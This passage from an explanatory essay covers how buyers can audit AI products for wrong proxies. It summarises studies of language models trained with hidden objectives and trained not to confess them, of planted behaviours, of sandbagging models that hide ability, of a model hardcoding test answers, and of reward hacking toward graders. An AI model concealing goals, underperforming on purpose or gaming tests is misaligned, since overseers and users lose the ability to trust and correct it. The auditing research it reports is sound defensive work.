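|---|---:|---:|
| Ill, staff had ordered tests | 9,990 | 9,000 |
| Ill, staff had ordered nothing | 10 | 1,000 |
| Well, staff had ordered tests | 90 | 9,000 |
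| Well, staff had ordered nothing | 89,910 | 81,000 |

A model that followed orders would be wrong for 100 of vendor A's patients and 10,000 of vendor B's. Vendor A's training would barely have discouraged this, so the hospital should test that vendor's product first for reliance on orders. Vendor B's product needs testing too, because the share of conflict cases that was enough to prevent a wrong goal varied from game to game.

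The vendor may be unable to share patients' records, but four totals for each suspected proxy reveal very little about any patient. Casper and colleagues describe one way to obtain them. The developer gives auditors a mock version of the data, the auditors use it to write their programs, and the developer runs those programs on the real data. The hospital could write its counting program this way without seeing a real record.

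Documents about how the model was built and tested are useful too. Casper and colleagues note that auditors who learn that an unrepresentative group of people supplied the training data know which biases to look for. If lawyers had ranked all the training letters, the benefits office would have good reason to test for tone. The vendor's own test results show what it has already examined, so the buyer can test other things.

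### Four teams and a hidden objective

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested how well auditors can uncover a planted goal. The researchers trained a language model to do whatever the scoring programs used in training would rate highly, even where users would dislike the result. The model had learned about these programs from invented documents, which claimed, for example, that the programs gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. The researchers also trained the model not to reveal its objective. Four teams that knew none of this then investigated the model.

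Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model inputs and read its answers, and it did not find the objective. The successful teams' methods included studying the model's internal activity, prompting it in ways that might reveal the objective, and searching the training data.

This is good evidence that greater access can help, but with only four teams, the fourth may have failed partly for other reasons. It is also unclear from the game whether the weights or the data mattered more, because the three successful teams had both. The data were unusually revealing, since they included documents about the tastes the model had learned to satisfy. The urgency score's training records contain no note explaining that the model follows blood cultures, so the hospital would have to discover that by counting.

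### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which let them repeat the exercise many times. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 language models. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, were easy to see, while others appeared only in certain circumstances. For example, one behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating other users normally.

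The researchers planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour.

| What the agent could do | Successful runs |
|---|---:|
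| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Also supply the opening words of many answers | 51.6% |
| Also have the model write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| Also have the model continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |

The three additions in the table are black-box tools, and every white-box tool tested did worse than all three. One white-box tool, which altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, reduced the success rate to 22.3%. The altered models often produced false confessions, which the agent wasted time investigating.

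A buyer with the weights has the best black-box tools as well as the white-box ones. The buyer can write the start of the model's answer, have the model play the user or bypass the conversation format, none of which many commercial services allow. Sheshadri and colleagues liken only the ordinary chat tools to what most services offer, so 35.5% is the more relevant figure for many buyers.

The best tools also seem to have worked largely by getting models to reveal their training data. Having the model continue plain text succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents. When the agent had models write users' messages, those trained to favour Anthropic's researchers invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. Following this clue, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one such model and 14 of 16 on another, but it rarely found it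 through ordinary chat. A vendor could have provided the same clue by describing the users in its training conversations.

The extra tools helped much less with models trained on example conversations. On the hardest of these, which had also been through the more effective training not to confess, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

### Ten guesses and false alarms

A success is less useful than it sounds because each run produces ten guesses. If each successful run contains one correct guess, a hundred runs with the best tool produce 58 correct guesses and 942 incorrect ones, though a few of the 942 may describe real faults because the original model had quirks of its own. A buyer would have to use conflict cases to check all ten guesses from a run, without knowing whether any was right.

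Every model in the experiment had a planted behaviour, so the results do not show how often the agent would wrongly flag a model without one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included such models. One team prepared five language models, two of which hid some of their ability in tests, and a second team had to identify those two. In the first phase, the second team could question the models and examine their internal activity. It identified one of the two but also wrongly flagged all three harmless models.

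The harmless models had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, because the first team could add them to cause false alarms. An ordinary product would probably look less suspicious. But a buyer that rejects every model that gives a few strange answers may reject good products, so it should run the same investigation on a model it already trusts and compare the results.

In the second phase, the investigators could also train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of the models that hid their ability, but it sometimes also improved harmless models. So if a little extra training improves the urgency score, the hospital cannot conclude from that alone that the model had a wrong goal.

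### Planted behaviours and natural proxies

A proxy that a model learns by accident may be harder to find than a planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into a finished model with thousands of examples or documents about one thing, and they acknowledge that such narrow training may make models easier to audit. The urgency score's reliance on staff orders would develop from ordinary records, along with everything else the model learned.

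In other respects the buyer's task is easier. The vendor is unlikely to have trained the model to hide that its urgency score follows blood cultures. The buyer also knows what the model is for, whereas the agent had to consider anything a language model might do. Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking an idea was much easier than thinking of the right one. One of their models faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the tests. A white-box tool revealed the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent still asked only general questions about puzzles and code. An experienced nurse who saw "blood culture at 3 a.m." in a list of influential features would probably know what to test next.

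In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that black-box auditors could not identify a narrow planted loyalty unless they knew whom it favoured, and even then they rarely succeeded. By contrast, a program that read samples of the training data could pick out planted examples.

### What a buyer should ask for

For most buyers, a good description of the training data and signal would probably help more than the weights. A hospital needs specialists to interpret a large model's internal activity, but its own doctors and analysts can understand what the labels recorded and how often patients were ill but had no orders. They can use that information to build conflict cases. In the maze study described earlier, training history alone was enough to predict most of the agents' clear preferences.

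A description of the training data has two weaknesses that the weights do not. The vendor may have written it carelessly or left out something embarrassing. Exact counts are harder to misstate than a general assurance that the data were "diverse", and the buyer can use the contract to make the vendor answerable for them. The description also applies equally to every model that the vendor could have trained on those data. D'Amour and colleagues found that models relied on different things even when only their random start differed, so the hospital still has to test the particular model it is buying.

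The case for a description is weaker with large language models, because nobody can count how many of their training texts have a tone that doesn't match the hardship they describe. The vendor can still say what human raters and automatic graders rewarded in the later stages of training, which may involve far less material. The benefits office could also ask the vendor to let it have the model continue plain text or write users' messages, which the vendor can allow without giving away the weights.

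### Assessors inside the companies

A vendor that will not show customers its training data may show it to an outside assessor. Casper and colleagues compare this to financial auditing, where confidentiality clauses and rules on conflicts of interest let outsiders examine sensitive records.

Some developers of large language models have begun to do this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it, such as training information, is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. In October 2026, Anthropic therefore gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in a few narrow categories, including details of model design. METR may say publicly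 whether it thinks the redactions are justified.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that assessors will receive what each evaluation needs, which can include source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. Mowshowitz approves of the assessors chosen but thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

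Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made a similar complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, who could have told assessors what they were missing. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

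More companies may follow. According to Anthropic, the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

These assessors may find things that no customer could. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a plan for a team of six to spend four months investigating, among other things, whether OpenAI's training rewards models for getting round human control. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that, as reinforcement learning goes on, models can increasingly favour what graders prefer over what users ask for. The benefits office could test for this by giving a model tasks in which the most impressive answer breaks an instruction.

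An assessor can also tell buyers how far to trust a vendor's own tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the developer wanted). If Transluce finds that a test misses most cases of a fault, a good result on that test is weak evidence that a model lacks the fault.

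None of these assessments covers the ranking of benefit claims. An assessor who studies a language model at OpenAI does not see the instructions that a contractor later adds, the letters that claimants write or what the caseworkers count as serious hardship. A favourable report may also cover a different version of the model than the one the office uses. And these programmes do not cover the small company that might sell a hospital its urgency score.

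Redactions can also withhold details that a buyer needs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Conclusions alone may be enough for readers who want to know whether to worry, but the hospital could not work out which orders to delete from its test records if it knew only that "training sometimes favoured the wrong features".

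Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for deeper access partly on the grounds that some recent incidents arose long before the models were finished, so tests of the finished models could not have caught them. This is a strong reason to place assessors inside a company that develops powerful models, but it matters less to a benefits office, which uses only the finished product.

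Buyers of more ordinary products could hire an assessor themselves. Suppose 100 hospitals use the same urgency score and jointly pay an assessor to count, under a confidentiality agreement, how often each suspected proxy failed to match illness in the vendor's records. One count would be enough for all of them because their models were trained on the same data. Each hospital would still have to run its own conflict cases, since the assessor cannot know how often that hospital's night staff overlook a patient who is getting worse.
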